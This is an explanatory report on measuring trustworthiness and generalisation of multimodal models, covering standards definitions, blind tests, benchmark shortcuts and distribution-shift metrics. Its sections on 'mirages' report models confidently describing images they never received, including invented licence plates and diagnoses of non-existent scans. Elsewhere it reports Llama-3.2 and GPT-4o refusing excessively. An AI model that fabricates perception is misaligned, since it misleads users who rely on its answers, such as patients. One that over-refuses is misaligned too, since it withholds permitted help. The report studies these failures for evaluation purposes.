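# Measuring the trustworthiness of deployed multimodal models together with their generalisation

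## What trustworthiness, reliability and generalisation mean for a multimodal model

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, still images, audio or video. People use these models to ask about a photograph, summarise a recorded meeting or read a scanned form. Evaluators test whether the models deserve the trust people place in them, and many also test how the models handle inputs unlike those developers used to train or test them. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse, partly because standards bodies and researchers use the words trustworthiness, reliability, robustness and generalisation in overlapping senses.

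### How an image or a sound reaches the language model

Most multimodal models are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of some thousands of numbers. A photograph has no words to split into tokens, so another component has to turn it into embeddings of the same length. In the usual arrangement, described in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026), developers train an encoder on images or sound, train the language model separately on text, and join the two with a connector. The connector is usually a small network that converts the encoder's output into the language model's format.

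For an image, software first cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. The encoder computes a list of numbers for each patch. The connector converts these lists, sometimes merging several into one, and the system places the result in the same sequence as the embeddings of the user's question. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write this as a composition of functions, which in simplified notation reads

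answer = LM(C(E(image)), T(question))

where E is the encoder, C the connector, T the step that turns text into embeddings, and LM the language model. If E or C drops a detail, LM can only guess at it. Some connectors compress heavily: for an image of 576 patches, the model LLaVA passes on 576 embeddings, Qwen2.5-VL 144 and Idefics2 only 64.

Multimodal models handle sound in a similar way. The model described in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses an encoder derived from the speech recogniser Whisper, with a two-layer adapter as the connector. Some newer models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B applies one linear transformation to patches of 48 by 48 pixels and another to 40-millisecond windows of audio, then passes the results straight to the language model. Harwath and colleagues fed it the same recordings with different texts and images, and found that the internal representation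 of the sound hardly varied between them in the first 12 of its 48 layers. This suggests that those layers do an encoder's work inside the language model.

An answer can go wrong at any step. To find out what connectors lose, Li and colleagues trained a second network to rebuild the encoder's output from the connector's output, and looked at where it did badly. In one example, the question "What is the fifth number?" was asked about a photograph from a collection taken by blind and low-vision people. LLaVA wrongly answered "18", and several of the image patches that held the answer were among those the second network rebuilt badly. Li and colleagues also checked whether images with similar embeddings before the connector still had similar ones after it. Roughly half of an image's nearest neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL. These changes are not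 always harmful, since Qwen2.5-VL's embeddings were more than twice as good for finding matching bird photographs after the connector as before it.

Researchers disagree about how far the language model can compensate for weak visual representations. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three models, so that the image embeddings carried less context, and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss. By contrast, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the encoder inside one multimodal model did worse than the original, unmodified encoder on all six tests, and that the language model did not make up the difference on three of them.

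The language model can also be the source of the error. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models gave the same answer to classic optical illusions and to altered versions of them. And one modality can disturb another. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding an image, even an irrelevant one, could change the answers to text-only questions. In all these cases the user sees a fluent but wrong answer, so an evaluator has to change one thing at a time to tell the causes apart.

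### The model and the deployed system

Most users interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), software that resizes images, filters that block some inputs or answers, and tools such as web search. An evaluation score applies to the combination that the evaluator ran.

Resizing alone can determine whether small print stays legible. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the long edge of an image on the standard tier may have at most 1,568 pixels, and the image may fill at most 1,568 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels therefore shrinks to about 1,270 by 950, and lettering 30 pixels tall shrinks to under 10. Google's *Media resolution* guide describes several levels that developers can choose from to trade detail against cost and speed. OpenAI's interface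 rejects an image that still exceeds 30,000 patches after resizing.

The image detail setting can change scores substantially. OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, a blog post by a company that sells access to many models, compares two settings on 1,730 questions from the benchmark MMMU-Pro Vision. GPT-5.5 answered 65.2% correctly at the low setting and 79.0% at the automatic one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose only from 75.5% to 78.4%. Gemini's ten-point lead at the low setting therefore became a lead of less than a point for GPT-5.5 at the automatic one. The company ran each setting only once, so that narrow lead means little, but GPT-5.5's gain of nearly 14 points is too large to be chance with this many questions.

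Other changes are harder to spot, such as a developer running the model at lower numerical precision to suit particular hardware. ISO/IEC's draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, DIS 24029-3 (2025), recommends a statistical check when that happens. For reasons like these, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) mainly evaluates the deployable system, with its prompts, tools, interfaces and guardrails.

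### Definitions in the standards

The vocabulary ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders ...". According to its notes, the relevant characteristics depend on the context and the product, and verifiability includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. The definition can therefore be applied only once someone has named the stakeholders and their expectations. The notes' examples of characteristics include accuracy, reliability, robustness, safety, privacy and transparency. Generalisation, fairness, honesty and calibration are not listed, but the list is open and an evaluator may add them.

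Two definitions of reliability are in circulation. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes the engineering definition from TS 5723, in which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The AI vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", a wording included in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a collection of definitions made for a standards working group. This report follows the second definition and uses "system reliability" to mean the property of behaving as intended, and consistently, in use. A system must meet both conditions, so a model that misreads every expiry date in the same way is unreliable even though it is consistent.

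Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when inputs are changed, degraded or partly missing. Under the TS 5723 definition, as NIST cites it, a robust system maintains performance "under a variety of circumstances". The wording in ISO/IEC 22989 is "under any circumstances", which no finite test could establish. NIST gives a single definition under the heading "Robustness or generalizability", so an evaluator who follows NIST and reports robustness and generalisation as separate merits counts one property twice.

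The standards and the research frameworks also disagree on whether robustness is part of reliability or the reverse. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, treats robustness as part of reliability. Raza and colleagues assess reliability under robustness, one of their eight dimensions. Two published "reliability" scores may therefore rest on quite different tests. The wording may also change, because the British standards body BSI lists ISO/IEC TS 5723 as current but under review, and NIST is revising its framework.

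Reliability can also describe the test rather than the system. Measurement reliability is the stability of a score when someone repeats the test or another rater marks it. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly on both Monday and Tuesday, but misses a different 100 each day. The score is stable, but the model answered 200 questions correctly on only one of the two days, so it is unreliable for a user who depends on any of them. Conversely, a model can give identical answers every time but have an unreliable score because two raters disagree about which answers are correct.

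### Where generalisation belongs

Generalisation is how well a model's performance carries over to inputs unlike those used in training or in the main test. The difference between the two sets of inputs is called a distribution shift. Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, so an outside evaluator can usually show only that the new inputs differ from those in the main test.

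Whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on the system's declared purpose. ISO/IEC's draft gives the example of a speech recogniser intended for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter and a cheap microphone are difficult conditions within its intended domain, while Austrian German falls outside it ("out of distribution"). A different mix of speakers also falls outside it. If the developers planned for equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the actual speakers are men, performance may shift even though no single voice is unusual.

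Researchers have related generalisation to trustworthiness in three different ways. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, treats out-of-distribution generalisation as one of six perspectives on trustworthiness, alongside safety, hallucination (stating or depicting what the input does not support), fairness, privacy and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs that an attacker has designed). To test generalisation in models that answer questions about images, the researchers altered ordinary photographs using three corruptions, such as blur and noise, and three painting styles. The test has 960 questions on recognising objects, counting them, locating them and naming their attributes. GPT-4o did best on both the ordinary and the altered images, but its performance was still about 16% lower on the altered ones. Counting had the largest drops, at about 30%.

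Those drops probably overstate how much accuracy models would lose if the same blur were applied to randomly chosen photographs, because Xu and colleagues kept only items that stand-in models had answered correctly in the original version and wrongly in the altered one. This selection makes the test demanding and useful for finding weaknesses.

An older scheme treats generalisation as part of reliability. In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) divided reliability into uncertainty (whether a model's confidence is informative), robust generalisation, and adaptation (whether it learns from few examples). They tested ten types of task on 40 datasets. Robust generalisation included accuracy on familiar data as well as under shift, so a model could score higher on reliability by becoming more accurate on familiar data. Plex consisted of separate vision and language models, and the scheme did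 not cover agreement between modalities.

The remaining option is to treat generalisation as a capability, separate from trustworthiness, and compare the two. Zhang and colleagues compare trustworthiness with general capability in this way, though their five aspects of trustworthiness (truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy) already include robustness to shifted inputs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a ratio. It divides accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy and caps the result at 1, so a weak model can still score as robust.

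In an invented example, two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions about photographed product labels, such as whether a food contains milk. On clear photographs, A answers 900 correctly and B answers 800. On blurred versions of the same photographs, A answers 720 correctly and B answers 700. A is more accurate in both conditions, but B is more robust as measured by the ratio of blurred to clear accuracy, because it keeps 87.5% of its accuracy on clear photographs (700/800) while A keeps 80% (720/900).

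Suppose also that A averages 0.80 and B averages 0.78 across consistency, honesty and calibration. Which model looks more trustworthy then depends on the role an evaluator gives to generalisation.

| Treatment of generalisation (the ratio) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the trustworthiness score | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Inside, as one of four equal parts | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| Inside twice, as "robustness" and as "generalisation" | 0.800 | 0.818 |

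If the evaluator replaces the ratio in the second row with plain accuracy on the blurred photographs, A leads again, by 0.780 to 0.760, although neither model has changed.

Whether generalisation is placed inside or outside the trustworthiness score matters even more to anyone asking whether models that generalise well are also trustworthy. If the score averages four properties that are uncorrelated across a large set of models and have equal variance, and one of them is generalisation, it will correlate with generalisation at 0.5 solely because it includes it. If generalisation is counted twice, the correlation rises to 2/√7, or about 0.76. These correlations mostly reflect how the score was built, so a study shouldn't report them as a discovery. Evaluators have to leave generalisation out of the score to answer that question. They can include it when the score is for a deployment decision,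 provided that they count it once and name the quantity used to measure it.

### The usual indicators

No test can cover everything users expect of a system, so evaluators measure indicators. Rabanser and colleagues, who study AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), drew theirs from aviation, nuclear power and car-making. Engineers in those fields want a system to behave the same way each time, degrade gradually under stress, signal when it is likely to fail, and limit the harm when it does. For multimodal models, the indicators are usually consistency, robustness, honesty and calibration. Average accuracy hides these properties, which users need when they do not already know the right answer.

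A model is consistent across repeated runs if asking again would not change its answer. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed and 1 if they all succeed or all fail, so consistency needs to be read alongside accuracy. Multimodal models can also be assessed for cross-modal consistency, which means giving the same answer when the same content arrives in different modalities, such as a photographed label and its typed text. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

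Robustness matters because users' photographs are seldom as clean as those in a test set. Honesty, in the narrow sense used here, means not presenting something as seen, heard or known when the input does not support it. Honesty matters especially for multimodal models because a language model can plausibly describe a label that it could not read. Calibration is the match between a model's stated or computed confidence and how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. A well-calibrated system can use abstention, which means declining to answer, in doubtful cases. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers.

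Safety, fairness and privacy cover people whom those four indicators can miss, including people who never use the system. A model may answer a dangerous request accurately, consistently and with well-placed confidence. An accurate answer can also violate someone's privacy. When Xu and colleagues showed models street scenes without landmarks, GPT-4o named the right country for 98% of them and the exact US-style ZIP code for 27%, and the models hardly ever declined. A model that generalised better to unfamiliar streets would do worse on this privacy measure.

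A model can score well on fairness by refusing to answer, because refusing everyone treats every group alike. Llama-3.2 had the lowest group-unfairness scores among the image-reading models in MMDT, which Xu and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal. Its refusals also gave it the worst score on a companion test of whether models sacrifice historical accuracy for fairness. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall average because, they argue, good behaviour 99% of the time can conceal a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

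### The claim to write down first

Evaluators still have many choices to make, and it is better to make them before seeing any scores. ISO/IEC's draft requires developers to specify at the start of a project the intended domain, the disturbances they expect and the measures they will use, and to justify the thresholds they set. Evaluators of a multimodal model can do the same in a short written claim that names the system, its use, the inputs it will receive and the failures that matter.

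Such a claim about model A might concern a shopping app that uses one fixed version of A and shrinks every photograph to 1,270 pixels on its long edge. People with food allergies use the app at home to check whether an English-language label lists an allergen, and some of their photographs are blurred or badly lit. The worst failure is telling a user that the label doesn't list an allergen when it does, while declining to answer is only a nuisance.

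The totals for A and B are not enough to choose between them on that claim. A fails to give a correct answer 280 times on the blurred photographs, and B fails 300 times. Suppose A denies an allergen that is on the label in 40 of its failures, and B does so in 10. The allergy app should then use B, even though it is less accurate overall. A shop that only wants to sort its stock by brand could reasonably pick A from the same totals.

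## Checking that the questions need the image

The allergy app has to read labels, so its test should measure how well a model reads them. A model that correctly answers "Does this milk chocolate contain milk?" may have read the label in the photograph, or it may have inferred the answer from the words "milk chocolate" in the question. Researchers usually check for this by asking the same questions without the images. They have run such "blind" tests since at least 2015, and recent models do surprisingly well on them.

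### How a question can give away its answer

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. A knowledge-based shortcut uses what a language model learned in training. A model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from the usual height of refrigerators. A statistical shortcut uses regularities in the test itself. In VSI-Bench, a test about videos of rooms, "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions. In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that involve one.

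The options in a multiple-choice test can also give away the answer. If three of the four are implausible, a model can pick the fourth without the photograph. If a test is public, its questions and answers may be in the model's training data, because developers collect that data from the web.

To separate the two kinds of shortcut, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until the model had been tested on every question. Training raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, so the text of those tests reveals a good deal about the answers. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Its correct answers there probably come mostly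 from knowledge. A blind test without this training can miss statistical shortcuts. The untrained Qwen2-7B scored close to 25% both on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and on MMStar, whose designers had selected questions that need the image, but training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar.

Ordinary training may encourage models to rely on shortcuts. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses the image V with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their training loss is

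H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

where A is the answer, Q the question and H the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. When the question gives most of the answer away, a model loses little by ignoring the image. Ahmed and colleagues also ran five models without images on questions from ten domains. At least one model was right on 46.1% of the questions, and the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1 point in one domain to 77 in another.

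### Answers about images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as a confident description of an image that the model never received. To count mirages, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories. They sent models each question with no image or further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether the response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither.

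The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average. Most rates rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. Gemini 3 Pro gave the licence plate as "BYR 3342", from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of non-existent medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt stating that one image was attached. Diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. Heart attacks and melanomas were among the common diagnoses.

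The judge's question did not cover whether the response described an image, so a confident general answer would also count as a mirage. GPT-5 also judged its own responses. But Ahmed and colleagues found similarly high rates with a stricter method. Their judge saw a caption of the image the model had received, and they compared its verdicts with 420 human labels. Ten unmodified models had mirage rates between 45% and 88% when given blank or unrelated images.

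### Accuracy without the images

A mirage can still contain the right answer. To measure how often this happens on established tests, Asadi and colleagues defined the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images

The study tested four frontier models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover general and academic subjects, while VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medicine more broadly. Without any images or video frames, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

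The prompts probably helped the models answer without images, because they named the benchmark and, on five of the six benchmarks, told the model that it must select exactly one answer. In a separate check, naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both tests where the researchers tried it, which suggests that the model had learned something about those datasets in training. The mirage score therefore reflects how many questions a model can answer correctly without the image when pressed to answer, whereas the mirage rate shows how it behaves when it can say that the image is missing.

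ReXVQA is a chest X-ray benchmark with four options per question. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of its public training questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the result.

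GPT-4o wrote the questions and answer options in *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) from the written radiology reports, without the X-rays. None of the seven automatic checks tested whether a question could be answered without the image. A model trained on 100,000 such questions can learn patterns in how GPT-4o writes them. The human comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because the readers were three radiology residents, doctors still in specialist training, who had no comparable chance to learn those patterns. They answered questions on 200 cases and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%.

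Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of running a blind test. In one, they gave GPT-5.1 the question as though the image were there. In the other, they told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and equal in two. The researchers suggest that the model reasons differently when it behaves as though it has an image, and picks up cues that it doesn't use when guessing. But this is an inference from scores, and the prompts also differed in that only the guessing prompt asked for reasons. Whatever the explanation, benchmark designers who remove only the questions that a model can guess on request will leave some that it can answer blind.

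### Altering the options and the images

Removing the image doesn't show which other clues a model used to answer. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by altering medical questions in several ways, starting with removing the images from questions published by two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. GPT-4o lost 29.6 points on NEJM and about one on JAMA. The JAMA scores are therefore little evidence of how well either model interprets images.

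They then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. GPT-5 scored as follows.

| Change to the questions | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options reordered | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced with "Unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
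| One wrong option replaced from another question | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced from other questions | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The last row is the most informative, because GPT-5's blind score fell to the level of guessing when the wrong options were unrelated to the question. This suggests that the original wrong options helped point to the right one, since the score should have held up if GPT-5 had simply memorised the answers. With the image, the unrelated options made the questions much easier. The effect of reordering is less certain, since a fall from 37.7% to 32.0% is only ten questions out of 175, and o4-mini's score did not change. Gu and colleagues interpret the gain from "Unknown" as a sign that models eliminate it as a weak option rather than use it to abstain, but OpenAI's o3 lost about three points from the same change.

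In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% on the originals and 51.7% after the swap. They see this as evidence that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, though they accept that the new images may be harder. The result also shows that GPT-5 was using the images. If it had ignored them and repeated its original answers, it could have scored at most 16.7%, because all its correct answers were now wrong.

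Reading a model's explanation cannot replace these tests. Gu and colleagues checked explanations by hand and found correct answers justified by features that were not in the image.

### What the ratios hide

In an invented example, an evaluator gives models A and B a new version of the label test, with 1,000 four-option questions. With the photographs, A scores 84% and B scores 78%. Without them, A scores 60% and B scores 42%. A's mirage score is 60/84, or 0.71, and B's is 42/78, or 0.54.

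Another ratio measures how much of the remaining gap to full marks the photographs close:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

This is 24/40 (60%) for A and 36/58 (62%) for B. A no longer leads on this measure, though it still gives more correct answers with the photographs.

The mirage score does not correct for guessing. A model that answers every question correctly with the photographs and guesses without them has a mirage score of 0.25 on a four-option test and 0.5 on a yes/no test. A model that guesses in both conditions has a mirage score of about 1, even though it has found no clues. The evaluator can subtract the 25% expected from guessing from both accuracies before dividing. A's mirage score then becomes 35/59, or 0.59, and B's becomes 17/53, or 0.32, which widens the difference between them.

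Asadi and colleagues at Stanford report that, on every benchmark, each model's accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy it gained from them. On VQA-RAD, whose test has 430 yes/no questions, guessing without the images would be enough to produce that result.

A low mirage score can also come from refusals. On the 175 NEJM questions, GPT-4o scored 46.3% with the image and 3.4% without it, because it often declined to answer when the image was missing. Its mirage score of 0.07 therefore reflects these refusals more than how well it reads images.

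The gap-closing ratio is less affected by chance. Consider a model that guesses every answer without the photograph. If it recognises the answer to a share p of the questions with the photograph and guesses the rest, the ratio equals p regardless of the number of options. But the ratio compares the models on different questions. The 40% that A missed without photographs may be harder than the 58% that B missed, and equal ratios would then understate A's ability to read labels.

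Both ratios also fail to show how many right answers became wrong when the photograph was added. A's 24-point gain could come from 280 questions that it got right only with the photograph and 40 that it got right only without it. Evaluators should therefore publish, along with the totals, how many questions each model got right in both conditions, only with the photograph, only without it, and in neither.

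### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark. Every model first answers all the questions without images. The evaluator removes each question that at least one model got right, then scores all the models with images on the remaining questions. An optional step, which the researchers did not use, trains a text-only model to find further questions to remove. They cleaned three benchmarks using three models, keeping 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. The blind scores and mirage scores below are calculated from their counts.

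| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 72.8% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 52.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 39.1% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 41.1% |
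| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 23.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 22.1% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 15.4% |

Two of Gemini 3 Pro's mirage scores are below 0.5, which contradicts the claim that blind accuracy always exceeded the accuracy that images added. The model was the most accurate with images on all three benchmarks and the least accurate without them.

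Cleaning changed the order of the models on two benchmarks, but only in second and third place. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points before cleaning and trailed it by one point, or about five questions, afterwards. The evidence that GPT-5.1 lost its lead is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is now behind. On MedXpertQA-MM, the same two models were nearly level before cleaning.

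B-Clean also removes many good questions. If three models guess independently on a flawless five-option question, the chance that all three are wrong is (4/5)³, or 51%. The procedure would therefore discard about half of a flawless five-option test and 58% of a four-option one, and each added candidate model would increase these shares. It actually removed between 74% and 77% of questions, so lucky guesses could account for much of the removal.

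The surviving questions are also unusually hard, because the models answered them wrongly without the image. A model that is still influenced by the wording when it has the image will tend to repeat those wrong answers. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the cleaning.

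When filters remove questions from a benchmark, a useful control is to remove the same number at random. Brown and colleagues did this after removing 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters. For a model they had trained on similar questions, the filters widened the gap between its scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the widening depended on which questions were removed. The filters also changed what the test covered, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

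Cleaning the questions may not remove every cause of mirages. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that models sometimes answer from the wording and sometimes from an internal stand-in for the missing image. They used GPT-5-mini to judge which questions a person would need the image to answer. Such questions made up 98% of the mirage-like cases in VQA-RAD, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. In VQA-RAD, the wording of the question lowered one model's confidence in the right answer, so text clues don't seem to explain its behaviour there. The evidence is only correlational so far, but if the hypothesis is right, rewording the questions would not stop mirages that come from the internal stand-in. The results also suggest that human reviewers cannot tell which questions a model will answer without the image, as the 175 NEJM questions showed,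 so an evaluator has to run the models to find out.

### When prior knowledge is fair evidence

Doctors read a patient's history before they look at an X-ray, and shoppers know that milk chocolate contains milk. Users want a deployed model to use such evidence too, so it would be odd to mark it down for doing so. Brown and colleagues allow for this by letting the benchmark's designer decide whether to rewrite a question, change the mix of answers or accept the bias. The JAMA questions may be a good test of clinical reasoning, as long as nobody cites the results as evidence that a model can interpret images.

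This defence applies only to evidence that will be available when people use the app. Someone who uploads a photograph of a label does not supply four options that include the right answer, and an answer leaked from a test does not help with a new product. Accuracy that depends on such clues will not carry over to the app, so an evaluator has good reason to exclude it.

Real knowledge carries over better, but it fails on exceptions. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 labels list what the product's name suggests and 100 do not, such as a dark chocolate that contains milk. A model that ignores the photographs could score 90% and still get every exception wrong, although the allergy app is meant to catch those exceptions. The evaluator could report accuracy on the exceptions separately, or ask each question about two photographs with different correct answers, as the benchmark VQA v2 does. Knowledge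 of chocolate can still help, but a model that ignores the photographs will get at most one answer in each pair right.

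## Measuring accuracy when inputs change or go missing

Even when no question can be answered without its photograph, a test measures only how well a model reads the photographs in that test. Users of the allergy app will use old phones in dim kitchens to photograph packets that weren't in the test. To estimate how much accuracy the model keeps under such conditions, evaluators change the inputs and test it again. The result depends on which change they choose and how they express the loss in accuracy.

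### Kinds of change

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) separates natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from synthetic shifts, which researchers create by altering existing images. A natural shift might come from a new country, camera or style of packaging. Tests on natural shifts come closest to deployment, but they seldom show why a model fails, because several things usually change at once. Some natural shifts are tiny. In one test, Taori and colleagues scored each model on the frame it handled worst among neighbouring video frames that look alike to people.

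Evaluators create graded corruptions artificially, by adding measured amounts of noise, blur or compression to a picture. These simulate the effects of a weak camera, a shaking hand or a messaging app that shrinks files. The picture is otherwise the same in every version, so a drop in accuracy can be attributed to the corruption, provided the right answer has not changed too.

Tests with unfamiliar objects or scenes represent cases such as a newly released product or an ordinary one in an unusual place. Reworded prompts represent users who phrase questions differently from the test's writers. Evaluators can also change the image and the wording together. *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift* (2026) tests image and text changes separately and together, although its text changes are not meant to cover everything that real users might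 write. The combined test matters because a clear question may help a model interpret a bad photograph, and that help disappears when the question is also badly worded.

Finally, a modality can be absent because an upload failed or a microphone was muted. *Shift Happens* (Ni and Goyal) lists missing modalities, shifted inputs and uneven data quality as reasons multimodal models fail unpredictably in the real world. Unlike the blind tests described earlier, a missing-modality test is meant to show what users would lose. The evaluator should score questions that can still be answered from the remaining inputs separately from those that can't. If a meeting recording has no sound, for example, a model can still read the slides, but it should decline to say who objected to them.

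### Ways to express the loss

Four measures are common:

absolute drop = clean accuracy − shifted accuracy

relative drop = absolute drop / clean accuracy

worst-condition accuracy = the lowest accuracy in any condition tested

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − the accuracy expected from clean accuracy

To calculate effective robustness, an evaluator needs results from a set of reference models. In the invented label test, suppose that these models follow the line shifted = 0.9 × clean − 5, where "clean" is the percentage accuracy on the main test and "shifted" is the percentage accuracy when the photographs are poorly lit. A and B then compare as follows.

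| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 84% | 78% |
| Poor lighting | 66% | 68% |
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop | 21.4% | 12.8% |
| Expected under poor lighting | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| Effective robustness | −4.6 points | +2.8 points |

The choice between A and B depends on how often users' photographs are poorly lit, even though B looks more robust on every measure. If a share q of the photographs are poorly lit and the rest are clear, A's overall accuracy is 84 − 18q and B's is 78 − 10q. A therefore gives more correct answers when fewer than three quarters of the photographs are poorly lit.

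The model with the higher average accuracy can also have the lower worst-condition accuracy. Suppose A scores 80% on labels with glare and 79% on creased packets, while B scores 72% and 70%. Over the three difficult conditions, A averages 75% and B 70%, but A's worst result (66%) is below B's (68%). The worst result matters most when some users are always in the bad condition, for example because their kitchen has one weak bulb. When an evaluator tests many conditions, the lowest score is partly due to bad luck, so that condition is worth retesting with new questions.

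Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness because researchers often claimed that a training method made image classifiers more robust when it had simply made them more accurate everywhere. They tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. For the expected accuracy, they fitted a line to 78 standard models, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs without any special robustness method. In their notation, the effective robustness of a model f is

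ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the fitted line. The line fitted very well in places. On ImageNetV2, a careful reproduction of the original test, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly (r² = 1.00), and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, r² was 0.95.

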